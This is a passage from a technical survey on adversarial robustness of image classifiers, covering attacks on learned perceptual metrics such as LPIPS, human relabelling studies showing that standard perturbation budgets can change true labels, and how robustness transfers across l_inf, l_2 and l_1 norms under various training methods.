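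### A distance learned from human judgments

A natural reply is that the pixel norm was the wrong distance and a better one would save the argument. The usual candidate is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, describe how it compares two images:

1. It runs both through the early, convolutional part of an image classifier and records the features at every position in a few of the layers.
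2. It rescales the features at each position to unit length.
3. It multiplies each feature by a weight, takes the squared difference between the images, averages over positions and adds up the layers.

The LPIPS weights were fitted to the choices of viewers who saw a reference picture and two distorted versions and picked the version closer to the reference. LPIPS agrees with human choices 69% to 70% of the time, depending on the network, compared with 63% for l_2 distance. People score only about 74% on the same test, so LPIPS closes more than half of the gap between l_2 distance and human performance.

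But that test uses ordinary distortions such as blur, and a threat model has to hold for any change an attacker can find. LPIPS relies on a neural network, so it is open to the same attacks as a classifier. Kettunen and colleagues attacked it in both directions, seeking similar-looking images that LPIPS rates as far apart and different-looking images that it rates as close.

To make different images count as close under LPIPS, researchers took a photograph and set the limit at the LPIPS distance of a slightly noisy copy. Within that limit, they searched for the image most like an unrelated photograph. The results looked very different from the original and were about 16 times as far from it in l_2 as the noisy copy. The researchers also made similar images count as distant by maximising LPIPS while allowing only a small l_2 change. The altered image looked almost the same as the original,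 but the LPIPS distance between them could be three times the average between two different photographs.

Their fix, E-LPIPS, averages the distance over many random shifts, flips, colour swaps and changes of scale, with the same changes applied to both images. It also uses more of the network's layers. The second column below gives the l_2 distance reached in the first attack, as a multiple of the noisy copy's distance. The third gives the distance reached in the second attack, as a multiple of the average distance between different photographs.

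| Measure | Different images made close | Similar images made distant | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, VGG network | 16.2 | 3.12 | 68.7% |
| LPIPS, SqueezeNet | 15.2 | 1.74 | 70.1% |
| E-LPIPS | 3.0 | 0.63 | 69.2% |

E-LPIPS is clearly harder to attack, but an attack can still push a near-copy almost two thirds as far from the original as a different photograph. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took 12,227 comparisons on which all the human judges had agreed. They altered the image that people had judged closer, to try to make the measure rank the other one closer. With changes of less than 4 grey levels per value, PGD reversed 78% of the correct judgments by LPIPS with AlexNet, the most widely used version, but only 24% of those by plain l_2 distance.

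Ghildyal and Liu then shifted pixels slightly in images to fool that version of LPIPS, and tested the same images on other measures. The images reversed 21% of the correct judgments from E-LPIPS, a repaired measure meant to replace LPIPS, compared with 6% for LPIPS with the VGG network. The researchers checked by eye that the changes were imperceptible and ran no separate user study, but the average change was under two grey levels.

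Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, tried adversarial training instead. They first showed that l_inf changes of up to 0.05 could push nearly every test image past an LPIPS distance of 0.5, where people can see the difference, according to earlier work. They call changes of 0.05 nearly imperceptible, which is doubtful because 0.05 is almost 13 grey levels, and viewers of the panda noticed gradient noise at 4. Their retrained measure kept the distances well below 0.5, even when the attack targeted it directly. However, this test only checks whether an attack can make similar images register as distant, so a measure that gave every pair of images a small distance would also pass.

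Researchers have also trained classifiers to resist changes within an LPIPS bound, which may improve robustness even if the bound poorly predicts which changes people can see. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) replaced the distance formula with human judgment. During their search, a person repeatedly picked the candidates closest to the original, and it took only around ten questions to find a misclassified image. People largely agreed with one another, and their choices could differ from an l_1 ranking. This method can find individual attacks, but nobody can certify a classifier over a set that only a person can recognise.

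### Attackers who don't need to hide

The other reply is that invisibility was never the point. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

- a given image with changes that nobody can detect;
- a given image with any changes that preserve its content;
- any input that looks genuine;
- any input with the required content, such as an advertisement;
- anything at all.

Only the first kind of attacker needs an invisible change, and the researchers could find no convincing real case of such an attacker. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. A banned visitor trying to get past a face-recognition camera and a guard needs only a disguise that looks like an ordinary face, because the guard has no original photograph to compare it with.

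Sharif and colleagues disagree, arguing that an attack nobody recognises is more dangerous because people can often stop one they do recognise by ordinary means, as when airport staff detain someone in an obvious disguise. Gilmer and colleagues accept that being hard to notice helps attackers, who can then deny everything or keep using the attack for longer, but they argue that attackers who can't manage it will use a visible change instead. I find this persuasive for systems that sort images with nobody watching, and many are automated so that nobody has to. Where a person does check the images, Sharif and colleagues have the better case.

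A person who notices a change may not suspect an attack. In *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (2024), 20 volunteers looked at images with a faint added pattern. About 86% noticed the pattern, but around 60% still took the images for normal ones and attributed the pattern to a watermark or a reflection. *SoK* (2024), a review of what attackers know and can do, extends indistinguishability beyond small changes to a given image. Its test is whether an observer with human abilities can tell attack inputs from harmless ones, though it loosens this to "stealth" for practical use. An image can pass such a test at any distance from any original, and a small ε does not ensure that it will pass.

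## Does a small distance keep the correct label?

When we compute robust accuracy, we assume that every image in a perturbation set has the same correct label as the original. People can notice a change and still give the image the same label, so we can't use evidence about visibility to determine how often this assumption fails.

### The oracle and the smallest label-changing distance

Tramèr and colleagues write O(x) for the label that people would give an image x, and call O the labelling oracle. It covers every point in [0,1]^n and returns "garbage" for images that show nothing on the list of classes, such as static. For an image x with correct label y, they define

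ε*(x) = the distance from x to the nearest image whose oracle label is neither y nor garbage

If the budget is smaller than ε*(x), no image within it shows a different class, though some may show nothing recognisable. Nobody can compute ε*(x), because people would have to inspect every image around x. But if people assign one altered image to a different class, its distance from x is an upper bound on ε*(x).

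An invariance example is an altered image x' within the budget whose oracle label O(x') has changed from y to another class, although the classifier still predicts y. In an ordinary adversarial example, the prediction changes while the oracle label stays the same.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this work, gives two simple examples. A classifier that labels every image "3" is perfectly robust around every 3, but it mislabels every image made by turning a 3 into another digit. A more realistic classifier rounds each pixel to black or white before classifying the digit. The rounding removes most small changes, which makes the classifier very robust in l_inf. But it also removes a stroke drawn at just under half brightness, even if that stroke turns a 1 into a 4.

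### Why no single budget works

Suppose x₂ is the nearest image to x that people would label differently, at distance ε*(x), and x₁ is an image farther from x that people would still label y. A budget below ε*(x) leaves out x₁, so a classifier can be fully robust and still get x₁ wrong. If the budget is large enough to include x₁, it also includes x₂, and a robust classifier must wrongly label x₂ as y.

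Two images can be a small l_2 distance apart and still have different correct labels. Tramèr and colleagues replace the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which is an l_2 change of 19. Random noise of the same l_2 length leaves the bird easy to recognise. Shifting a striped image of ImageNet size by one pixel is an l_2 change of 194, about ten times as large, but doesn't affect what the picture shows.

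Jacobsen and colleagues show one classifier failing in both ways on an artificial task that Gilmer and others designed in 2018. The classifier must tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. It measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the dimensions, and it still scores almost 100% on ordinary test points. An attacker can slide a point along the outer sphere into the ignored dimensions until the classifier places it on the inner one. The attacker can also push an inner point out to the outer sphere through the ignored dimensions without changing the classifier's answer. Ordinary attacks, which try to change the answer, work only on the outer sphere, so a test that used only those attacks would miss the failure on the inner one.

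### A distance that always agrees with people

Call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, all images with the same label as x are closer to it than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. The proof is short:

1. Suppose someone has an aligned distance. Store one correctly labelled image per class, which for MNIST means ten digits. If a new image shows a 7, the stored 7 is closer to it than the other nine, by the definition of alignment. Copying the label of the nearest stored image is therefore always correct.
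2. Now suppose someone has a classifier that is always correct. Set the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned.

Researchers with an aligned distance would therefore not need to train a classifier. But the lemma does not rule out every small budget. Alignment requires any two frogs to be closer together than any frog and any truck, while a budget only has to stay below ε*(x) for the images in use. Experiments are needed to check whether the usual budgets do.

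### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues tested the MNIST budgets by trying to change which digit people saw without exceeding them. Their automated l_inf method takes a training image of another digit and rotates, shifts and stretches it to fit over the original. It then moves each pixel of the original towards that image by at most ε. Their l_0 method starts in a similar way but keeps only the groups of pixels that matter for the new digit. Its successful examples changed an average of 26 of the 784 pixels. Neither method uses the classifier under test. One member of the team also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget.

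Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. The human label counted as changed if at least 70% of the people chose the same new label.

| Change | Judges switched label |
|---|---|
| l_0, automated | 55% |
| l_inf 0.3, automated | 21% |
| l_inf 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l_inf 0.4, automated | 37% |
| l_inf 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The judges agreed unanimously on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so they were not careless. The results at 0.3 undermine the usual argument for that budget, that rounding each pixel recovers the original black-and-white digit. People don't round pixels when they read, and they can see a grey stroke at 0.3 as part of a digit, presumably more easily when the attacker has also faded the original strokes to 0.7.

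On the automatically generated l_inf 0.3 images that judges relabelled, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. These percentages come from only a couple of dozen images, but when the team trained a series of networks at different budgets, the networks with larger budgets also agreed with the judges less often. Even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than the undefended one on changes of 0.3 and above.

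### A sound certificate for the wrong label

The same team tested a network that other researchers had certified at 87% accuracy for an l_inf radius of 0.4. Its labels matched the judges' labels on 60% of the automated examples (63% in the paper's detailed results) and 12% of the hand-made ones.

A network that always returned the original label would get almost exactly these scores. The judges chose a different label for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so such a network would score 63% and 12%. The certified network returned the original label on 96% of the automated images.

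The certificate's proof is still correct, because it shows only that the prediction is the same everywhere in the ball. If that prediction is the original label and the ball also contains a digit that people read differently, the certificate guarantees that the network misclassifies that digit.

If the 50 hand-edited digits are typical, at least 75% of test images are both certified and open to relabelling, because 87% are certified and 88% are open to relabelling. In that case, the network can agree with people throughout the ball on at most 25% of test images.

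Such a network can do well on ordinary test images because MNIST contains only centred, upright, nearly black-and-white digits with no faint extra strokes. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting bright pixels. In MNIST the count is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and an attacker can't easily alter it within a budget of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images made networks agree with the judges more often, but at large budgets they still did worse than the undefended network.

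### The reply from class separation

MNIST budgets are unusually large, and the budgets for photographs may be safe. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) offers some support for this. It measures the l_inf distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images in the restricted version of ImageNet, which uses a subset of the classes.

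| Dataset | Within the training set | From test to training set | Budget they considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 8/255 (about 0.031) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

All of these distances are more than twice the budget, which is enough for a simple proof that high accuracy and high robustness are compatible in principle. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and an attacker moves an image by less than r. The altered image is then less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so a classifier that returns the nearest class gives the original label for every such image. Yang and colleagues point out that the proof concerns every image the source could produce, while they measured only the images in the datasets.

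The proof doesn't show that the original label is still correct. On MNIST, the smallest separation is 0.737, more than twice 0.3, so the nearest-class classifier would be perfectly robust at a budget of 0.3. But at that budget the human judges relabelled a fifth to a quarter of the digits, and the classifier would be wrong about all of those. Separation measures distances only between images in the collection, and an attacker can make images outside it.

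A difference in a single value is also enough to produce a large l_inf separation. Two CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.212 apart if one of their 3,072 values differs by 54 grey levels.

### Relabelling attacked CIFAR-10 images

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* provides the most direct evidence at a budget commonly used for photographs. The team trained the leading CIFAR-10 network, which misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three team members and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low.

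The team called an attacked image valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one human did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the human raters chose the same wrong label, so the attack had apparently produced a picture of another class. The rest showed no clear object.

The human raters gave the original label to about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images. Assuming they would have been right about all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. They scored about 25 percentage points higher on the unaltered versions of the attacked images, so they misread roughly 300 of the originals too. The attack therefore accounts for only six or seven of the 9.5 points they lost.

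A network that labels images as these raters do would score about 90% on the benchmark, not 100%. The leading network's 73.71% is about 16 points below that ceiling, and it rises to 79.49% if the invalid images are left out. The team's scaling laws, which predict robustness from network size and training data, also level off near 90%. This supports the ceiling only weakly, because the forecast extends to about 10^30 arithmetic operations, up to a billion times what the leading network needed.

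The ceiling could be too low or too high. It could be too low because there were only three raters, all from one research group, and other people might recognise more of the images. It could be too high because the attacks targeted the network, and attacks designed to mislead the raters might have lowered their scores further. The team also didn't look for label changes around the 7,371 images on which the attacks failed. If a nearby image had a different correct label, the network would probably still give it the original one, which would make it an invariance example.

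The 90% figure is consistent with the proof by Yang and colleagues, which allows 100% robust accuracy on separated data. A classifier could exceed 90% by keeping the original label on images that no longer fit it, as the certified MNIST network did. The benchmark score doesn't show whether a classifier has done this or has become better at recognizing images.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives a more informal report. A lecture audience saw two CIFAR-100 images attacked at 8/255 and chose labels from a short list of classes. They picked the labels that the attack had aimed for, in one case labelling a house as a road. We can't estimate how common this is from two selected images.

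*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) removes the contradiction from the definition by counting a change as adversarial only if the true label stays the same. Someone still has to check the labels, though. Leaving out the 727 invalid images doesn't create a permanent benchmark, because attacks on another network will produce different images.

### Larger photographs

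For ImageNet, the clearest label changes come from perturbations well above the usual budgets. In the nine-category experiment of *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, people saw each photograph for a fifth of a second. When researchers used an adversarially trained network to design perturbations with an l_2 norm of 30, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size had almost no effect when researchers designed them with an ordinary network or made them by blending in a real photograph of the target animal.

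An l_2 length of 30 is ten times the usual ImageNet budget of 3, and about five times the largest l_2 change that an l_inf budget of 4/255 allows. Tramèr and colleagues cite a smaller change, of 16/255 in l_inf, that made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. That is still four times the usual l_inf budget. These results leave open whether labels change within the usual ImageNet budgets.

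The largest perturbation that preserves the correct label also varies between images. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that attacks could change the class a person would see in low-contrast images at budgets where high-contrast images kept theirs. A single ε for a whole dataset may therefore be too large for a grey bird against a grey sky and smaller than necessary for a red truck on snow.

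### Training with label-changing images

Addepalli and colleagues divide the images in each perturbation set by whether they keep the oracle label. Ordinary adversarial training gives all of them the original label. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, an attacked frog can look partly like a deer, but the network is still trained to classify it as a frog. Raising the budget of ordinary PGD training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9%.

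Their method trains as usual up to three quarters of the final budget and then alternates between two kinds of image:

- To make images that probably keep their label, the attack raises the loss but pays a penalty for LPIPS distance from the original. The network learns to respond to the result as it does to the original.
- To make images that may lose their label, the attack has no such penalty and can use a larger budget. The network then sees a reduced version of the change, and learns to give an answer between its answers to the original and to the full change. A frog that is turning into a deer can therefore get a partly deer-like answer.

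No human labels these images, so the network's own output stands in for the oracle. On the largest CIFAR-10 network that Addepalli and colleagues tested, the method kept clean accuracy at 85.3% and, compared with a leading earlier method, raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 56.2% to 58.0%. At 16/255, accuracy rose from 30.9% to 35.3% under two attacks that use no gradients. They chose those attacks because gradient attacks on robust networks tend to add features of another class to the image, while random search tends not to.

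With a smaller network, removing both special treatments lowered clean accuracy from 80.2% to 77.2% but raised accuracy under a gradient attack at 16/255 from 22.7% to 24.9%. The version without them, which requires the original label, therefore looks better if judged only by that attack. This would be expected if some of the attacked images had really changed class, but no human judges checked whether they had.

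The method assumes that every image within 8/255 of the original keeps its label. The 2024 relabelling study casts doubt on this, although its attacks targeted a more robust network, which may have made the altered images look more like other classes.

### Do robust networks see the categories people see?

A network could be robust around every photograph in a test set and still classify other images very differently from people. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) adjusted random noise until a network was more than 90% confident of a class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. Across 18 networks, the images tended to vary in fewer directions when the network had higher robust accuracy, but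 even for the most robust networks they varied in far more directions than photographs do.

The comparison with people is less reliable than the comparison between networks. People would also recognise a cat in a photograph with light random noise, and that noise varies in all 3,072 directions, so the set of images they would call a cat is much larger than a collection of cat photographs.

Reznik and colleagues took four ImageNet networks trained to be robust at 4/255 (ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L). For each pair of networks, they searched an image generator's output for pictures that the two networks confidently put in different classes, such as lion and race car. They found 1,008 such images and asked sixty people to choose between the two classes, with ten people judging each image.

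On images designed to make two networks disagree, each network matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than guessing. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the networks did no better than chance.

The two networks in a pair always disagree, so their agreement rates with people must average 50%, but one could have scored 85% and the other 15%. In simulations where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%, far higher than any of the four real networks.

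These images were not small alterations of any photograph, so the result is not a failure of robustness at 4/255. Adversarial training constrains a network's predictions only near its training photographs. Elsewhere, the robustness objective doesn't determine the boundaries between categories.

The images were also unusually hard for the networks they targeted. Seventeen other robust networks from RobustBench, which were not used to make the images, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The researchers found no sign that the networks with higher robust accuracy among these 17 agreed with people more often.

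## Does robustness under one l_p norm carry over to another?

Logic alone carries robustness over from one norm to another only when the second ball fits inside the first.

For example, LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8% on CIFAR-10 at an l_2 radius of 0.42. That ball contains every l_inf change up to 0.42/55.4, or about 1.9/255, so the network's robust accuracy at that l_inf radius is at least 55.8%. In the other direction, Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% accuracy at an l_inf radius of 8/255. The largest l_2 ball inside that l_inf ball has a radius of 0.031, so their certificate gives no guarantee at the usual l_2 budget of 0.5.

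An attack that succeeds within one perturbation set also succeeds within any larger set that contains it. The leading CIFAR-10 network has 73.71% robust accuracy at l_inf 8/255, and every image that fooled it lies within an l_2 distance of 1.74 of its original. Its robust accuracy at that l_2 radius is therefore at most 73.71%. Anything these bounds don't settle has to be measured.

### Measured transfer on CIFAR-10

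Croce and Hein trained WideResNet-28-10 networks, each for a single norm, then attacked each network under all three norms with the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack. The last column gives union accuracy, the share of images on which the network stays correct under all three norms.

| Trained for | Clean | l_inf 8/255 | l_2 0.5 | l_1 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_inf | 82.6% | 52.0% | 59.7% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
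| l_2 | 88.2% | 35.9% | 70.9% | 36.1% | 31.3% |
| l_1 | 83.7% | 30.7% | 65.1% | 61.6% | 30.7% |

Robustness carries over well to l_2. Under l_2, the network trained for l_1 comes within 6 points of the one trained for l_2, and the network trained for l_inf comes within about 11, although l_inf training guarantees almost nothing at the l_2 budget. Transfer from l_2 to the other two norms is weaker but still substantial compared with a smaller undefended network, which scored 0% under all three.

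Robustness carries over worst from l_inf to l_1. Under l_1 attack, a network trained for l_inf has a robust accuracy of 9.1%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained for l_1. An l_1 attacker can change single values by far more than the attacks used in l_inf training. Making the network more robust under l_inf doesn't help much, since a much larger l_inf network trained with extra data scored 65.6% under l_inf but only 8.1% under l_1.

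On MNIST, robustness under l_2 or l_1 does not carry over to l_inf. Croce and Hein tested networks at budgets of 0.3 for l_inf, 2 for l_2 and 10 for l_1. The networks they trained for l_2 or l_1 scored 0% under l_inf. The network they trained for l_inf scored 90.0% under l_inf, 8.4% under l_2 and 6.0% under l_1.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) explain in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* why a network trained against l_inf attacks on MNIST is weak under other norms. Its first layer learns thresholds at pixel values of about 0.3 and 0.7. An l_inf attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't push a black pixel past the lower threshold, but an l_2 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn four black pixels white.

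The thresholds also mask gradients, because making a black pixel slightly brighter has almost no effect on the output. Under an l_2 PGD attack, the l_inf network kept 78.1% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a network trained for l_2. An attack that uses only the network's predicted labels reduced the l_inf network's accuracy to 14.0%. Testing with gradient attacks alone can therefore greatly overstate how well robustness carries over to another norm.

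### ImageNet and the design of the network

Croce and Hein also tested ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained. They produced the l_1 network in the third row by training the l_2 network for one more epoch (one pass through the training set) on l_1 attacks. XCiT-S is a small transformer.

| Network | Trained for | Clean | l_inf 4/255 | l_2 2 | l_1 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | l_inf | 62.9% | 29.8% | 17.7% | 0.0% |
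| ResNet-50 | l_2 | 58.7% | 25.0% | 40.5% | 14.0% |
| ResNet-50 | l_2, then l_1 | 56.8% | 18.0% | 37.1% | 28.7% |
| XCiT-S | l_inf | 72.8% | 41.7% | 45.3% | 2.7% |

Transfer from l_inf to l_1 is again the worst. The ResNet-50 trained for l_inf also does poorly under l_2, but XCiT-S, trained for the same norm, does better under l_2 than under l_inf.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, traced part of such differences to the first few layers. They trained two versions of the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T for l_inf robustness. One starts by cutting the image into separate 4 by 4 patches, and the other replaces this step with two small overlapping convolutions. Their l_inf scores were almost equal, at 37.1% and 37.6%. The overlapping version scored higher under l_2 attacks of size 2 (40.2% versus 28.9%) and l_1 attacks of size 75 (18.6% versus 8.8%).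 Singh and colleagues leave the reason open.

A change in training can even improve robustness under one norm while reducing it under others. Adding heavy data augmentation (strong random alterations of the training images) to the version with patches raised its l_inf accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5% but lowered its l_2 and l_1 accuracy by about 4 points each. An l_inf leaderboard is therefore a poor guide for choosing a network to withstand l_1 attacks.

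### A task where l_inf and l_1 robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no training method can give both kinds of robustness. Their artificial task has two labels, +1 and −1, which are equally likely. Each input consists of:

- one strong feature, which equals the label with some fixed probability, say 95%, and otherwise equals minus the label;
- d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean η times the label, where η is a small number, α/√d.

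If d = 10,000 and α = 3, then η is 0.03. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 300 or −300, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

With an l_inf budget of 2η, or 0.06, an attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.06. This moves the sum by 600 and makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other label, while the strong feature hardly changes. An attacker with an l_1 budget of 2 can barely affect the sum, but can use the whole budget to flip the strong feature from 1 to −1 or back. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists l_inf attacks and fails against l_1 attacks, and the reverse is true of one that relies on the sum.

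A cleverer combination of the features doesn't help, and the proof takes only a few steps:

1. Start with an input labelled +1 and let the l_inf attacker reverse its weak features. The result has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1.
2. Start with an input labelled −1 and let the l_1 attacker flip its strong feature. The result also has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1.
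3. The two attacks produce inputs with exactly the same distribution. Any answer that is right after one attack is wrong after the other.
4. The same holds with the labels swapped, so accuracy under these two attacks adds up to exactly 100%.

A classifier with 90% accuracy under l_inf attack therefore has at most 10% under l_1 attack. A classifier that always answers +1 has 50% accuracy under both attacks, and no classifier has a higher average accuracy across the two.

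The proof depends on attacked inputs from different classes being indistinguishable. On CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets, this would require an image of a frog and an image of a truck to differ by at most 8/255 at nearly every pixel value, with the excess over 8/255 at the remaining values totaling at most 12. Ordinary photographs of different classes differ by much more than that.

The sum of measured scores can also exceed the 100% limit. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against both norms, with budgets of 4/255 for l_inf and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for l_1. It scored 65.7% on l_inf and 62.5% on l_1, for a total of about 128%. Networks trained separately for each norm scored 71.0% and 66.2%, so training against both modestly lowered the scores.

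Tramèr and Boneh caution that their task is much simpler than real data. They suspect that networks rely on superficial statistics of images that behave somewhat like the weak features. If so, the construction explains how the conflict can arise in today's networks, but it does not limit what a better classifier could do with photographs.

### Training against several norms at once

There are three main approaches to training for l_inf, l_2 and l_1 together.

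Worst-case training uses the most harmful change in any of the three balls (l_inf, l_2 and l_1). The simplest version, MAX, runs a separate attack for each norm and trains on whichever result has the highest loss. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) instead proposed a single attack, multi steepest descent (MSD), which tries a move for each norm at every step and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

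Average training (AVG) runs all three attacks and trains on all the resulting adversarial examples. Alternating training runs only one attack per batch of images, so it takes about as much compute as training for a single norm. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) picks the norm at random.

Croce and Hein's extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT) uses l_1 and l_inf attacks but not l_2, because a linear classifier that is robust at the usual l_1 and l_inf budgets is also robust at the usual l_2 budget. They found support for omitting l_2 in deep networks too, since the l_2 attack almost never had the highest loss during MAX training. E-AT picks l_1 or l_inf at random, favouring the norm under which the network currently makes more errors.

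The table gives their results for WideResNet-28-10, at the same budgets as before.

| Method | Clean | l_inf | l_2 | l_1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 79.9% | 48.4% | 65.3% | 50.2% | 47.4% | 2,479 |
| MSD | 80.6% | 48.0% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 46.9% | 1,554 |
| AVG | 82.5% | 45.4% | 68.0% | 55.0% | 45.1% | 2,771 |
| SAT | 80.5% | 45.9% | 66.7% | 55.9% | 45.7% | 925 |
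| E-AT | 79.9% | 46.6% | 66.2% | 56.0% | 46.4% | 921 |

The best union accuracy rises from 31.3% with single-norm training to 47.4% with MAX. But the MAX network is less accurate under each norm than the network trained on that norm alone, by 3.6 points under l_inf, 5.6 under l_2 and 11.4 under l_1. Its clean accuracy is 2.7 points below that of the l_inf network and 8.3 below that of the l_2 network. The five methods differ by only about two points in union accuracy, so the threefold difference in training time may matter more.

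Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest of the three single-norm scores, and here it nearly equals that score. Nearly every image that survives the l_inf attack also survives the other two. Tramèr and Boneh saw the same pattern and suggested that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the norm.

A few epochs of further training can also make an existing network more robust to a new norm. Croce and Hein took the large network with 8.1% accuracy under l_1 and trained it with E-AT for three epochs. Its l_1 accuracy rose to 58.3% and its union accuracy to 51.2%, while its l_inf accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. Training for three epochs on l_1 attacks alone raised l_1 accuracy more, to 70.2%, but cut l_inf accuracy to 33.9%.

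Robustness to the union of the balls does not cover mixed changes, such as half of an allowed l_inf change added to half of an allowed l_1 change. If the network were linear near each image, these mixtures would give the attacker no advantage. On the CIFAR-10 network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against both norms, mixed attacks lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

Certificates for the union are much harder to obtain. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p≥1* includes a network trained on attacks in all three norms that made errors on 4.9% of images under attack, but the verifier could not certify any image for it.

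### Results since 2024

*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 53.3% by further training an already robust network, and reached 29.1% on ImageNet. The method attacks each training image under both l_inf and l_1. When the network withstands one attack, training pushes its prediction under the other towards the same answer.

Robustness transfers poorly from l_inf to l_1 in measurements, which is a better reason to focus on that pair than the one Jiang and Singh give. They argue that the l_inf and l_1 balls have the largest volumes, but by the standard volume formulas, the l_2 ball of radius 0.5 is far larger than the l_1 ball of radius 12 at CIFAR-10 size.

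*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on correlations between a network's weights. Combined with Jiang and Singh's method, the penalty gave the best union accuracy in the paper's CIFAR-10 comparison, at two sets of budgets that both differ from the usual one. *Robust CurveMoE* (August 2026) uses a network with several expert parts and a router that chooses between them for each image. It reports a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, against 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on ImageNet-100 (a 100-class version of ImageNet), against 35.84%.

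The best union accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets is still 53.3%, about 20 points below the leading score for l_inf alone. Part of that gap comes from the larger network and extra training images used to get the l_inf score.

Papers define "union" accuracy differently, so their figures may not be comparable. *Generalist++* (2025) uses the word for the average of l_inf and l_2 accuracy. By that definition, the l_inf network in the first table would score 55.9%, but its accuracy under the union of all three balls is 9.1%.

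### How the budgets change the answer

How well robustness appears to transfer from one norm to another depends on both budgets. XCiT-S scored 2.7% at an l_1 budget of 255, which suggests that l_inf training gives almost no protection against l_1 attacks of that size. What appears to be the same network scored 22.7% when Singh and colleagues tested it at an l_1 budget of 75. Its l_inf and l_2 scores in the two studies differ by less than a point, so the smaller l_1 budget explains nearly all of the change.

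In the CIFAR-10 table, the network trained for l_2 scored 70.9% at its own budget of 0.5 but only 35.9% at l_inf 8/255. If the l_inf budget is lowered to 2.3/255, the l_inf ball fits inside the l_2 ball, so the network's robust accuracy under l_inf can be no lower than under l_2. One of the two settings in Jin and colleagues' comparison combines l_inf 2/255 with l_2 0.5. The l_inf ball again lies inside the l_2 ball, so it adds nothing to their union.

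Rules for matching budgets don't remove the problem:

- Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' rule would pair l_inf 8/255 with l_2 1.74 and l_1 96.4 on CIFAR-10. Each ball then lies inside the next, so robustness under l_1 would guarantee robustness under the other two norms, and the reverse would not hold.
- If every norm gets its budget from the drop in accuracy that an attack causes, as Duhme and colleagues do, a network has the same score under all of them, and any difference in robustness shows up in the budgets instead.
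- The usual budgets leave no ball inside another, but nothing makes 12 in l_1 as severe as 8/255 in l_inf.

The norm that limits union accuracy also depends on the budgets and the dataset. After multi-norm training, the limiting norm was l_inf on CIFAR-10 and l_1 on ImageNet, where the l_1 budget was 255.

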